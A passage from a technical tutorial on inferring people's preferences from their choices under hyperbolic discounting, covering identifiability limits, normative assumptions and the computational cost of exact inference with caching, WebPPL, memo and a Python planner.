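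In another example from their slides, John can climb a tall, spectacular mountain with a small risk of disaster or a short, safe one. He climbs the tall one. An observer who assumes that he weighed the risk exactly must conclude that he finds the view worth it. To model an agent who instead estimates expected utility by imagining N outcomes, the modeller changes only how the program computes the average. If the risk is 1 in 100 and John imagines ten outcomes, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is a disaster. His climb is then weak evidence of how he would feel about the risk if he had thought of it. The observer's program keeps the same outline, but it must also average over the outcomes John might have imagined.

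The observer can consider only biases that somebody has written down. If people procrastinate for a reason that no available θ describes, the observer will divide the probability among the agents in its model, and may be confident in a wrong one.

Each added bias also gives the observer another way to explain the same choices. In the gym example, the observer was nearly certain that the agent didn't want the benefits, but allowing for discounting brought that probability close to one half. Observing more episodes settled that case, but some pairs of explanations can't be told apart however many choices the observer sees.

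## What choices cannot reveal about preferences

In the gym example, three wasted memberships were enough to suggest that the agent wanted the benefits of exercise, but the observer already knew the price of the membership and how unpleasant exercise was. Without knowing these utilities, an observer may be unable to recover the agent's preferences, however many choices it sees. This is a question of *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, and only partly identifiable if the data would leave several values possible.

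### Two people who always choose alike

Ann and Ben are Naive discounters with k = 1 and α = 1. As in Skalse and Abate's model, only their present choices contain noise. Going home is worth 0 to both of them, and their other utilities are:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 1 |

Ann has the same utilities as the agent in the earlier gym example. Ben likes owning a membership, finds exercise mildly unpleasant and benefits little from it.

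At the gym, exercising is worth −1 to Ann, as it was to that agent, and −1.5 + 1/2 = −1 to Ben, so each exercises with probability 0.27. At the start, Ann plans to buy the membership and exercise, while Ben plans to buy it and go home. Both value buying at 1, so each buys with probability 0.73. Because their choice probabilities are the same, we could not tell them apart even from a record of a million visits.

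They need different advice, though. Without discounting, exercising once they are at the gym is worth 14 to Ann and −0.5 to Ben, so she should exercise and he should go home.

Many other people would make the same choices. If the benefits are worth E, exercising must have a utility of −1 − E/2 to match the choices at the gym, and the utility of buying must then match the choices at the start:

| Benefits | Exercising | Buying | Exercise and benefits, undiscounted |
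|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| 30 | −16 | −1 | 14 |

If the observer knows from some other source that buying has a utility of −1, only the last row remains, and the choices identify Ann's preferences. But knowing the utility of buying is not always enough. If the observer knew instead that it was 1, they could conclude only that the benefits were worth 6 or less. They would still not know what to advise, because the right advice changes at 2.

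Knowing the price would not help at all if Ann were Sophisticated. She would be certain of going home from the gym, so her choice at the start would depend only on the price. A Sophisticated Ann with utilities of −1, −16 and 30 makes the same choices as one with −1, −1.5 and 1. In Evans and colleagues' version, a Sophisticated agent allows for noise in its later choices, so the first Ann would buy 39 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. The observer could then tell them apart, but only by making an assumption about how people foresee their own random errors.

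### How much the choices determine

Skalse and Abate prove how far this ambiguity extends. Write Q(s, a) for the discounted value that an agent in state s attaches to action a. Softmax choice depends only on differences between the values of the actions in a state, so two utility functions produce the same choices whenever

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Two utility functions related in this way differ by *potential shaping*. It is *naive* potential shaping if Q is the value that a Naive agent calculates, and *sophisticated* potential shaping if Q is the value that a Sophisticated agent calculates.

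Naive potential shaping turns Ann's utilities into Ben's, with Φ = 29 in the state after exercise and 0 elsewhere. This lowers the benefits from 30 to 1. The utility of exercising has to rise by half of 29, from −16 to −1.5, because the benefits come one step later. For Ann, the plan to exercise added 2 to the value of buying. Ben does not find that plan attractive, so the utility of buying has to rise from −1 to 1.

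In their first theorems, Skalse and Abate prove that a Naive agent's choices determine its utilities only up to naive potential shaping, and a Sophisticated agent's only up to sophisticated potential shaping. Every choice of Φ gives utilities that produce the same choices. The theorems apply to episodic MDPs and assume that the observer knows the environment, the discount curve, the noise and the agent's exact choice probabilities in every state. An observer who knows less faces at least as much ambiguity. Skalse and Abate leave open the exact ambiguity for resolute agents.

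The ambiguity matters when an observer wants to know what the agent should do under another discount curve, for example with no discounting, but not when the observer only wants to predict the same agent in the same environment. Let d₁ be the agent's curve and d₂ the other one, each with a weight of 1 on the present. If d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1), then for every utility function R₁ there is another, R₂, that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. If d₁(1) ≠ γ, there is also a utility function that produces the same behaviour as R₁ under d₁ but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting at rate γ. Both results hold in any episodic environment where at least one action affects the chance of reaching some state other than the end.

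The proof builds the partner by adding x to the utility of entering a state and subtracting x/d₁(1) from the utility of every action available there. The two changes cancel when evaluated from one step earlier. Setting x = 14 gives Ann another double, with utilities of 13 for buying, −44 for exercising, −28 for going home from the gym and 30 for the benefits. The double also buys with probability 0.73 and exercises with probability 0.27, but should never buy a membership if utilities are not discounted.

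This theorem compares only the weights on the next step. It doesn't apply to a Reward-myopic agent with a cutoff of two or more and an adviser who doesn't discount, because both give the next step full weight. A companion theorem covers that pair, since the same ambiguity arises in at least one environment whenever two discount curves differ at even one delay that can occur. Both theorems apply beyond hyperbolic discounting. For example, an agent who discounts exponentially at 0.5 per step poses the same problem for an adviser who uses 0.99.

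### Evidence that can narrow the answer

The theorems allow any utilities, but observers usually know something about them. Few people enjoy paying for a gym membership, and even fewer would enjoy it as much as Ann's second double does while also hating to walk out of the gym. A prior can make such alternatives unlikely, but the choices can never correct that prior. If the observer starts with odds of 99 to 1 for Ann over Ben, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a thousand visits, because every visit is equally probable for both.

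A different environment can provide the missing evidence. At the start, someone could offer Ann and Ben a free visit on condition that they decide then, irrevocably, whether to exercise at the next step or go home. At that point, exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2 to Ann and about −0.42 to Ben, so she would choose it with probability 0.88 and he with probability 0.40. For each person, the choices under this offer and at the gym give the observer two equations, which have one solution for the effort and the benefits. Unlike the price, the offer works equally well for Sophisticated agents.

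The observer could also ask people what they enjoy. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a review of the economics of decisions over time, suggests several ways to find out which activities give immediate pleasure. One is to have people rate the pleasure on a scale. Another is to compare what they would pay to eat ice cream normally with what they would pay to eat the same ingredients with numbed taste buds. The gym poses a similar problem, because the observer sees only a combination of immediate effort and delayed benefits. Ann and Ben would presumably give very different answers if asked how much they had enjoyed being fit.

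Errors can also reveal preferences, if the observer knows their form. Without noise, Ann would go home from the gym every time, and the observer would learn only that exercising was worth less than 0 to her at that moment. With α = 1, the observer can infer from her odds of exercising that it is worth exactly −1. Naivety also helped, because once the observer knew the price, a Naive Ann's purchase revealed how much she valued the plan to exercise, while a Sophisticated Ann's refusal did not. Chan, Critch and Dragan made a general claim of this kind in the title of their 2019 paper, *Irrationality can help reward inference*.

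Choices under uncertainty can measure preferences even when the agent makes no errors. The diner in the earlier example walked to the noodle shop whenever p × (N − 3) was above 2, where p was the probability that the shop was open and N the value of the noodles. If the observer can vary p, perhaps by telling the diner how often the shop opens, and the diner starts walking there once p rises above 2/7, then N must be 10.

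### When the discount curve is unknown

So far the observer has known k. If they wrongly assume that Ann doesn't discount at all, they can still match her choices exactly by assigning a utility of 1 to buying and a total utility of −1 to exercise and its benefits. They will then conclude that she likes memberships and dislikes exercise, and they won't be able to detect the mistake from the data.

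Knowing that buying has a utility of −1 would expose this mistake, because a non-discounter with those preferences would buy only 27 per cent of the time. But it would not determine k. With k = 2, utilities of −9.75 for exercising and 26.25 for the benefits reproduce Ann's choices as well as the true values do. The benefits outweigh the effort for every k that fits her choices, though, so an adviser who doesn't discount could recommend exercise without knowing the true k.

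Economists have studied this problem in models fitted to records of choices such as purchases and medical decisions. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that, without further assumptions, such records cannot identify an exponential discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the result to Sophisticated agents with beta-delta discounting. Once the economist has set the utility of one action in each state to zero, then for any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the observed choice probabilities.

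That last step is a common convention, and the data cannot contradict it, but it can change the model's predictions about an intervention. In the gym example, enjoying the benefits is the only action in its state, so the convention would set their value to zero and hide the main difference between Ann and Ben.

Abbring and colleagues identify β and δ using *exclusion restrictions*, assumptions that an action has the same immediate utility in two situations that lead to different futures. Suppose a gym membership costs the same in May and June, but a June membership also includes a pool. If we infer from members' later choices that the pool makes next month 4 units better, and the log-odds of buying are 2 higher in June at α = 1, then buyers give next month half the weight of the present, so βδ = 0.5.

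This comparison yields only the product βδ. A product of 0.5 could mean an immediate bias of β = 0.5 with no further discounting (δ = 1), or no bias (β = 1) and δ = 0.5. To separate the two parameters, the economist needs at least three periods and a second restriction. Each restriction gives a polynomial equation in β and δ. Unless the equations are degenerate, they have at most (T − t₁)(T − t₂) solutions, where T is the number of periods and t₁ and t₂ are the periods in which the restrictions apply.

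A finite list of answers is a large improvement on Magnac and Thesmar's result, but may not help much in practice. Abbring and colleagues find that realistic amounts of data can give a precise estimate of βδ but only imprecise estimates of β and δ separately, because the two enter the equations in nearly the same way. They also report that an earlier proof for partially naive agents, which Fang and Wang published and used in a study of mammograms, was incorrect and incomplete. Abbring and colleagues' own method does not readily extend to Naive agents.

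Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, reports a stronger result, also for Sophisticated agents. When the number of periods is finite, changes in choice probabilities over time uniquely identify the utilities, β and δ. This doesn't contradict the non-identification theorem, which allows a different utility function in each period. A result like Tsubota's has to assume that something stays constant over time, and it doesn't show whether people's tastes do.

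Abbring and colleagues consider commitment a more promising source of evidence, because people commit in response to preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias. To their knowledge, nobody had yet formally used commitment choices to identify this kind of model. This evidence would work best for people like Fred, since a Naive agent does not pay for commitment.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

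All of these methods assume that the observer knows roughly how a person turns preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is any rule for turning a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees the complete policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together would produce it.

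Any reward function is consistent with the observed policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. If an assistant knows only the policy, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. For Fred the smoker, they would point to three very simple explanations:

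- Fred wants nothing, and his planner outputs whatever he does.
- Fred wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and he succeeds perfectly.
- Fred wants to avoid everything he does, and he fails perfectly.

No full explanation of Fred can be much shorter than his policy, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function produces that policy. Each of the three explanations above consists of the policy and a few extra lines, so they are among the shortest available.

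The explanation most people would accept, that Fred wants to quit and gives in to cravings, is probably longer. It has to specify how strong each of Fred's biases is in each situation, and his policy alone doesn't determine this. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person may change their mind about which of two choices is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported mostly by examples. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation of Fred is a single character.

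A related argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both a person's preferences and their planner leaves their behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. In Evans and colleagues' program, this means changing the sign of every utility and of α. The reversed Fred loves illness, hates cigarettes and reliably chooses what he likes least. Testing him in new environments wouldn't reveal the reversal, because he would act like the ordinary Fred in all of them. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one between Ann and Ben, which a single binding offer could resolve.

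An observer who uses the parameter list θ never considers the reversed Fred, because the prior on α contains only positive numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a restriction a *normative assumption*. It is an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and it cannot be learned from observation alone. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

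Learning what Fred wants by asking him also requires a normative assumption. His words are part of his behaviour, and a planner that reverses his preferences could reverse his statements as well. The observer has to assume that people usually say what they want. That assumption seems modest, and it rules out all three simple explanations above.

### Wrong models that predict well

An observer can also choose the wrong assumptions, and accurate predictions may hide the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this *misspecification* in a post on the Alignment Forum. Some of their examples involve mistakes about a person's abilities or knowledge. An observer who wrongly thinks that a person could have taken some action may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. An observer who doesn't realize that someone keeps forgetting a password may infer that the person enjoys resetting it.

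Long plans make such errors harder to notice. In another of their examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets the plan slightly wrong mispredicts two days and scores 98 per cent. An observer who selects models by accuracy would choose the first and then expect the person to carry on with the task even when a short cut to the goal appeared.

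Watching one person for longer and in more situations would help reveal their preferences, but companies mostly hold short records of many people. Even when they follow one person for years, they see mainly what happens online. They might record a student reading course notes every evening and miss the exam that explains it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the few predictions that depend most on what the person wants, such as what the student will do after the exam.

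Steinhardt and Evans describe one case that better data would not resolve. A long-term smoker would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he denies the health risks or is sure he would relapse. A model in which he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of real and imagined situations. They argue that the model may still be wrong about his values, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They think people recognise such cases from their own experience of addiction, which is difficult to turn into a formal assumption.

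Steinhardt and Evans also mention a proposal to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. Preferences would then depend on a particular kind of behaviour, which an observer could in principle predict. They regard turning the idea into a safe and practical algorithm as an open problem.

### Which self's preferences count

Even an observer who inferred Ann's utilities exactly would have to decide what they imply about her interests. Evans and colleagues compare options by their total utility before discounting. By that standard Ann should exercise, although each time she is at the gym she would rather go home.

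One argument for this standard is that it resembles the judgement Ann makes in advance. Hyperbolic discounters nearly ignore delay when they plan far ahead. Ann values exercising more than going home at every step before she reaches the gym, and her preference reverses only once she is there. The standard also gives every moment of her life the same weight, and it explains why someone like Fred would ask for help with quitting.

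However, the agreement among Ann's earlier selves depends on the numbers. If the benefits were worth 17 instead of 30, exercising would still be worth 1 in total, but Ann would prefer it only when the visit was more than fifteen steps away. At exactly fifteen steps she would be indifferent, and at every later point before the visit she would rather go home. The undiscounted total would then match what she preferred more than fifteen steps ahead but contradict what she preferred throughout the last two weeks. It also doesn't account for a steady, consistent preference for earlier rewards, which some people may have.

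Ericson and Laibson warn against assuming that the impatient choice is the mistake. They use "present-focused" instead of "present-biased" because "bias" implies an error. Some models they review produce the same reversals in a person whose preferences never change. In one type, resisting a temptation is unpleasant. Such a person might throw away cigarettes to avoid the struggle, but be right to smoke when a cigarette is at hand, because the unpleasantness of resisting would outweigh the benefit. A modeller who left out that unpleasantness would overestimate the undiscounted total for a plan to resist.

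The demand for commitment doesn't show which of these views is right. Ericson and Laibson note that pure commitment is rare in markets and that people will usually pay little for it, even in experiments designed to measure the demand. This is odd if most people disapprove of their own impatience and foresee it, but it is what one would expect if they are Naive. By the undiscounted standard, Naive people should get the most help. Ericson and Laibson list which standard of welfare is right as one of the field's open questions.

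They also describe a way to consult a person's earlier self, which is to ask what the person would like to choose in a given situation on a future date, while making clear that the answer is not binding. If Ann says today that she would like to exercise next week, and says the same after a week in which she went home instead, an adviser has better grounds for encouraging her than the undiscounted total alone provides. If she changes her answer whenever the gym is near, the adviser still has to decide which of her preferences to follow.

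## Computing the answer exactly and what it costs

To infer anything from a record of choices, an observer has to calculate how likely each candidate agent was to make them. The simplest exact method is *enumeration*, which visits every possible run of a program and adds up the weights. For the three coins, it visits all eight runs. The answer has no sampling error, but the number of runs multiplies with every random choice, so thirty coins have about a billion runs.

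### Solving each subproblem once

An agent might take 12 steps on a street map with 50 states, choosing among 4 actions at each step and always ending up where it meant to go. From one starting point there are 4^12, or about 16.8 million, sequences of actions.

The recursive agent program does more work than listing every possible plan. It evaluates each imagined next action twice, once in `act` to compute how likely the agent is to choose it and again in `expectedUtility` to compute what would follow. Each extra step therefore multiplies the work by 8 instead of 4, and a 12-step plan takes about 39 billion calls to `expectedUtility`.

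Nearly all of these calls repeat earlier ones. Walking north and then east usually leads to the same corner as walking east and then north, with the same number of steps left, so the rest of the plan is the same too. *Caching* stores the result of each call and looks it up the next time. In WebPPL, the programmer wraps the function:

```
var expectedUtility = cache(function(state, action, timeLeft) {
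  // body as before
});
```

The function now does its work only once for each of the 50 × 4 × 12 = 2,400 combinations of state, action and time left. For the agent on the line of whole numbers, with three actions and four steps, caching cuts 777 evaluations to 48. If the programmer caches only `act`, this removes one of the two evaluations, but the work still grows fourfold with each step.

Caching is safe because `expectedUtility` always returns the same number for the same arguments. `act` is also safe to cache because it returns a distribution. If it returned a single random action, the cache would store whichever action came up first and the agent would repeat it every time. The arguments should leave out anything that doesn't affect the answer. If the state included the full list of streets the agent had walked down, hardly any two calls would match and the cache would save almost no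 computation.

A discounting agent needs the delay as an extra argument. The delay can only be 0 at the first step and ranges from 0 to 11 at the twelfth, so there are 78 combinations of step and delay and 50 × 4 × 78 = 15,600 table entries. A Sophisticated agent needs all of them for its first choice, because it predicts each later self's choice at delay 0 and then evaluates the result at a larger delay. A Naive agent's first plan uses at most 2,400 entries, but the agent replans at every real step, so an observer who scores all twelve choices may need the full table.

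| Method | Size of the calculation |
|---|---|
| Recursive program without caching | 39 billion evaluations |
| List of all action sequences | 16.8 million sequences |
| Caching, no discounting | 2,400 entries |
| Caching, with delay | 15,600 entries |
| The same for 100,000 candidate agents | 1.56 billion entries |

### Programs that call themselves in a loop

Caching works in this example because every call depends only on calls with less time left, which finish first. The guess-and-check program for conditioning has no such order. When a guess fails, the program calls itself with the same arguments, so a cache would need an answer that the program is still computing. Enumeration also fails, because there are infinitely many runs.

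Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, solve the problem by treating the missing answer as an unknown in an equation. With the three coins, let x be the probability that guess-and-check eventually returns heads. A single guess has exactly two heads, including the first coin, with probability 2/8. It fails with probability 5/8, and the program is then back where it started. So

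x = 2/8 + (5/8)x

and x = 2/3, as before. A computer can also solve the equation by *fixed-point iteration*. It puts 0 into the right-hand side and gets 0.25, puts that in and gets 0.41, and reaches 0.6666 after twenty rounds. The value after n rounds is the probability that the program has returned heads within n guesses.

For a general program, the algorithm explores every branch but analyses each distinct call only once. If a branch needs the result of a call that is still under way, the algorithm sets the branch aside and resumes it each time it finds a new value that the call can return. It also records which calls depend on which, and uses this record to build a system of equations for the probabilities. Most calls depend on only a few others, so the algorithm groups the equations that depend on one another and solves each group after the groups it depends on.

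The equations become nonlinear when one run can make the same call more than once. Suppose a function stops with probability 1/3 and otherwise calls itself twice. The probability x that it finishes satisfies x = 1/3 + (2/3)x², which has two solutions, 1/2 and 1. Iteration from 0 converges to 1/2, which is correct because half of the runs never end.

Sharing work helps most when agents reason about each other. Alice's program draws her bar and then runs a model of Bob, so it solves Bob's problem once for each of her two bars. Bob's program likewise solves Alice's problem once for each of his. Twenty layers of reasoning take about a million queries without sharing and twenty with it. Stuhlmüller and Goodman measured the effect on a model of a listener who reasons about what a speaker knows. Their algorithm's running time grew linearly with the depth of reasoning, while the expected time for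 the sampling methods they compared it with grew exponentially.

They also tried the algorithm on a probabilistic version of a well-known logic puzzle. The inhabitants of an island can see everyone's eye colour but their own, and anyone who works out their own colour must leave at noon. A visitor announces that at least one of them has blue eyes. A lone blue-eyed islander would see no other blue eyes and leave on the first day. If there are two, each sees that the other did not leave on the first day, concludes that their own eyes must also be blue, and leaves on the second. With four blue-eyed islanders, the model predicts that all of them will very probably leave on the fourth day. Every islander reasons about every other islander's reasoning on the previous day, but islanders with the same eye colour do the same calculation, so the algorithm does it once for all of them. Even so, exact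 inference was feasible only for small populations.

The algorithm's result on an ordinary model, a tug-of-war example, was less impressive because plain enumeration could also have handled it. The example has at most twelve two-way random choices, and so at most 4,096 possible runs. The algorithm gave the exact answer after about six seconds, when the sampling methods were still imprecise.

Equations don't help if a program has no way to stop. If Alice and Bob reason about each other without a depth limit, Alice's odds of choosing the popular bar are 0.55/0.45 times Bob's, and Bob's are 0.55/0.45 times hers. Both conditions hold only if they both always go to the popular bar or both never do, but the program runs forever and returns neither answer. Even defining what such programs mean is hard in general. Zhang and Amin, in *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"*, give a formal definition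 for a language with both nested queries and unrestricted recursion, and point out that the combination makes it impossible to build up the definition layer by layer.

### Repeating the plan for every candidate

An observer who doesn't know the agent's parameters has to compute a plan for every candidate agent. With ten grid values for each of five unknown parameters, there are 100,000 candidates, and a sixth parameter would raise that to a million. Adding evidence takes much less computation, because once the tables exist, each additional choice requires only one lookup per candidate. The observer can also use the same tables to score the records of many people who face the same problem.

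Softmax divides the weight of the chosen action by the total weight of all the available actions, so the program must also value the actions the person rejected and everything that could have followed from them. In an ordinary query, the program can abandon a run as soon as the run contradicts the evidence, but in a query about an agent it has to finish the inner calculation first. If the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as how much money to save, the total becomes an integral, which often has no exact formula, and the observer needs its value for every candidate.

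Continuous parameters, such as a discount constant or a utility, cause a similar difficulty. They can take infinitely many values, so the grids Evans and colleagues used give exact answers only for agents whose parameters lie on the grid, and approximate answers for other agents.

A coarse grid can miss an explanation. In the donut example, a noiseless Sophisticated agent with k = 0.5 made the detour only if the salad's later utility was between 13.8 and 17.0. An observer who considers only utilities of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 has no value in that range, and will wrongly conclude that k can't be 0.5. The same grid also distorts the comparison between k = 1 and k = 2. The detour fits 15 per cent of the utilities from 0 to 40 when k = 1 and 24 per cent when k = 2, but the grid has one suitable point for each, so the two look equally likely. Softmax noise blurs these boundaries and makes the errors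 smaller. A modeller can check for the problem by doubling the number of grid points for each parameter and seeing whether the conclusions change, although with five parameters this produces 32 times as many candidates.

### Planning over beliefs

An agent that can't see the whole state has to plan for what it might observe as well as what it might do. With 4 actions and 3 possible observations, each step has 12 continuations, so six steps produce 12^6, or about 3 million, histories. Caching reduces the number to evaluate only when different histories lead to the same belief.

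The diner outside the noodle shop can have only three beliefs: the original one, certainty that the shop is open and certainty that it is closed. But the number of possible beliefs rises quickly with the size of the world. Suppose there are ten shops and the diner can learn about each one only by visiting it. Each shop is then known to be open, known to be closed or unknown, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible beliefs. The program has to combine each of these with the diner's position on the map.

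Bandit problems can be more manageable. Ten pulls on two win-or-lose arms can produce about a million histories, but if each arm's odds are fixed, only the numbers of wins and losses on each arm matter, and there are just 286 combinations of these. The program can take advantage of this by storing the belief as counts. If it stores probabilities and updates them after every pull, rounding can make the same evidence in a different order produce beliefs that differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and the cache will treat them as different problems.

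When one observation rarely makes the agent certain of anything and the order of events matters, there may be almost as many beliefs as histories. Uncertainty about the agent's initial belief adds to the computation, since an agent that starts with a different belief generally has different beliefs later.

### Sophisticated agents with no last day

A street map contains loops, because an agent can walk round the block and return to the same corner. These loops aren't a problem if the program counts the steps left, because the agent always returns with fewer. If nothing ends the episode, repeated calculation may not settle on one answer for a Sophisticated agent. It does for a time-consistent agent with an exponential discount factor below 1, because distant rewards count for very little.

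Suppose a task has no deadline. Working lowers the agent's utility by 1 on the day and brings a reward of 2.7 one day later, and k = 1. Today's self compares these plans:

| When the agent works | Value today |
|---|---|
| Today | 0.35 |
| Tomorrow | 0.40 |
| The day after tomorrow | 0.34 |
| Never | 0 |

If tomorrow's self will work, today's self prefers to wait. If tomorrow's self will wait and the next one will work, today's self should work. So without noise, working every day the agent still has the task is inconsistent, and so is waiting for ever. Alternating is consistent, whether the selves on odd days are willing to work and those on even days wait, or the other way round. These two patterns differ in what the agent does today.

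The ambiguity remains even if the modeller imposes a distant deadline. The agent works on day one if the last chance to work is on day 99, but waits if it is on day 100. Normally a modeller can shorten a long problem because events a hundred days away hardly matter, but here moving the deadline by one day reverses the first action.

Softmax noise leaves a single stationary answer, in which the agent works with probability of about one half each day, but iteration can fail to find it. At α = 100, starting from an agent who always works gives a probability of 0.007 that today's self works. The next round gives almost 1, and the values keep swinging between the two extremes. Repeatedly halving the possible range would find the answer because there is only one unknown, but a street map has unknown probabilities at every corner, and they all depend on one another. Skalse and Abate's proof that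 Sophisticated policies exist covers only episodes that end.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) proves that planning can be hard for a related agent in an endless world. At any one time, this agent discounts exponentially, but its discount factor changes from step to step. For example, a young person may care little about the future while knowing that they will care more in middle age. Like a Sophisticated agent, this agent predicts its later selves correctly. A plan is consistent if no self could do better by changing only its own action, and the computational problem is to decide whether some consistent plan starts with a given action.

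They show that this problem is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The result holds even for a very simple pattern, in which the discount factor stays constant until step T and then drops to zero. In the proof, the agent can take a tempting reward that is followed by a larger penalty. The selves up to step T avoid it, but later selves, who don't care about the future, always take it, so the decision process effectively ends shortly after step T.

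The result depends on writing T in binary. A number around a million takes only 20 binary digits, and one more digit doubles the number of steps. The ordinary method works backwards from T and takes time roughly proportional to T squared, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the description. If T is a fixed constant, or if the description spells it out as a row of T marks, the problem is no longer hard. The result therefore matters little for a ten-day task or a 12-step walk.

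The hardness also doesn't come from time inconsistency alone. The proof starts from the problem of planning for an ordinary agent with a constant discount factor and a deadline written in binary, which other researchers had already shown to be just as hard. The agent in the theorem is not a hyperbolic discounter, who would weight rewards by their delay from the present in the same way every day. Gan and colleagues leave other kinds of discounting to future work, so their theorem doesn't show how hard it is to plan for the Sophisticated agent in the endless task above. They warn, as the example with 99 and 100 days suggests, that ignoring distant rewards doesn't make the problem finite, because each self's result depends on the selves that follow.

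### Compiling agents into arrays

Within these limits, better compilers and hardware can make exact inference much faster. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo, a language for modelling people who think about one another. Its compiler turns enumeration into array operations, so a graphics processor (GPU) can calculate many entries at the same time, whereas the WebPPL program above fills its table one entry at a time.

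A modeller names the axes of the array to compute, such as the possible tastes and the possible actions, and then describes each agent. The guide in COSMOS Summer School's *memo tutorial sidebar* gives the form of a choice, which for Tom would be:

```
tom: chooses(place in Places, wpp=exp(alpha * eu(place)))
```

Here `wpp` means "with probability proportional to", so the line is the softmax rule. A `thinks` statement contains one agent's model of another.

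*memo*'s developers report on its project page that models run 3,000 or more times faster, with code a third as long. In *Building computational models of social cognition in memo*, Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner give a typical speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times over earlier approaches. These are the developers' own figures, and they include gains from both a better compiler and faster hardware.

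A thousandfold speed-up makes some larger models practical. With ten grid values per parameter, it allows three more unknown parameters. If each step of planning over beliefs has 12 continuations, it allows only two more steps, because the computation still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The compiler needs every random choice to have a finite number of outcomes. A modeller can cut a continuous range into fine slices, or keep only the million shortest hypotheses of an infinite set, and the answer is exact for the reduced problem. The developers recommend other languages for hypotheses with unlimited and varied structure, and for modelling a particular sampling method. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* says that memo can calculate how its results change with each parameter, so a modeller can fit a continuous α or k by gradient descent instead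 of searching a grid. Gradient descent finds one good value quickly, but it doesn't show the observer which other explanations fit almost as well.

memo also reports an error if an agent has knowledge it could not have, or directly controls someone else's choice. For example, it catches the mistake of passing the true state of the shop, instead of a belief, to the diner's imagined later self. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialised languages in general restrict what a programmer can write, in return for making programs in their field shorter, faster and less prone to error.

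Other exact compilers exploit different structure. Dice compiles a program with discrete choices into a compact diagram that shares identical parts, so it can be fast when many choices are independent, but it requires a fixed bound on every loop. PERPL allows recursion over lists and trees of any length, but its type system restricts how often a program uses each recursive value. Neither is built around nested queries, so a modeller would have to supply the agent's normalised choices in another way.

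### When a hand-written planner is enough

For a single agent in a small world with a known end, a modeller can do without a probabilistic language. This Python function plans for both types of hyperbolic discounter when moves have certain results:

```
import numpy as np

def softmax(x):
    w = np.exp(x - x.max(axis=1, keepdims=True))
    return w / w.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)

def plan(utility, next_state, steps, k, alpha, naive):
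    eu = {}
    for left in range(1, steps + 1):
        for d in range(steps - left + 1):
            value = utility / (1 + k * d)
            if left > 1:
                imagined = d + 1 if naive else 0
                choice = softmax(alpha * eu[left - 1, imagined])
                future = (choice * eu[left - 1, d + 1]).sum(axis=1)
                value = value + future[next_state]
            eu[left, d] = value
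    return {left: softmax(alpha * eu[left, 0])
            for left in range(1, steps + 1)}
```

`utility` and `next_state` are tables with a row for each state and a column for each action. The function starts with one step left and works backwards, so it computes each value before it needs it. For the 12-step walk, the inner loop runs 78 times and fills in 200 values each time, for the 15,600 entries counted earlier. An observer can run the function for each candidate agent and then apply Bayes' rule as before.

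A planner like this can be as fast as a specialised language. According to *memo*'s own package page, a POMDP solver takes 15 lines in memo and runs just as fast as a hand-optimised one of 200 lines. By that account, memo's advantage in this case is that the program takes less time to write. That time matters when a modeller is still deciding what the agent should be like. In WebPPL or memo, adding a belief, or a second agent who reasons about the first, is a local change. In the Python function, adding a belief would mean changing the shape of every table, and adding the second agent would mean writing another planner around the first.

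If the model is settled and the observer only needs to score many records, the short function is easier to inspect and less can go wrong in it. It is also a useful check on a probabilistic program. On a small map, the two should give the same choice probabilities to many decimal places, and a disagreement will often come from one of the two delays.

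## Approximating when exact inference is out of reach

Exact methods need tables of finite size. If an agent chooses from a continuous range, or holds a new belief after almost every history, the modeller has to sample instead, running the program many times with random draws and averaging the results. This is routine for a single query, and quadrupling the number of runs halves the typical error. But when one query is nested inside another, sampling can keep giving a wrong answer however long the computer runs.

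### Tom's sampled dinners

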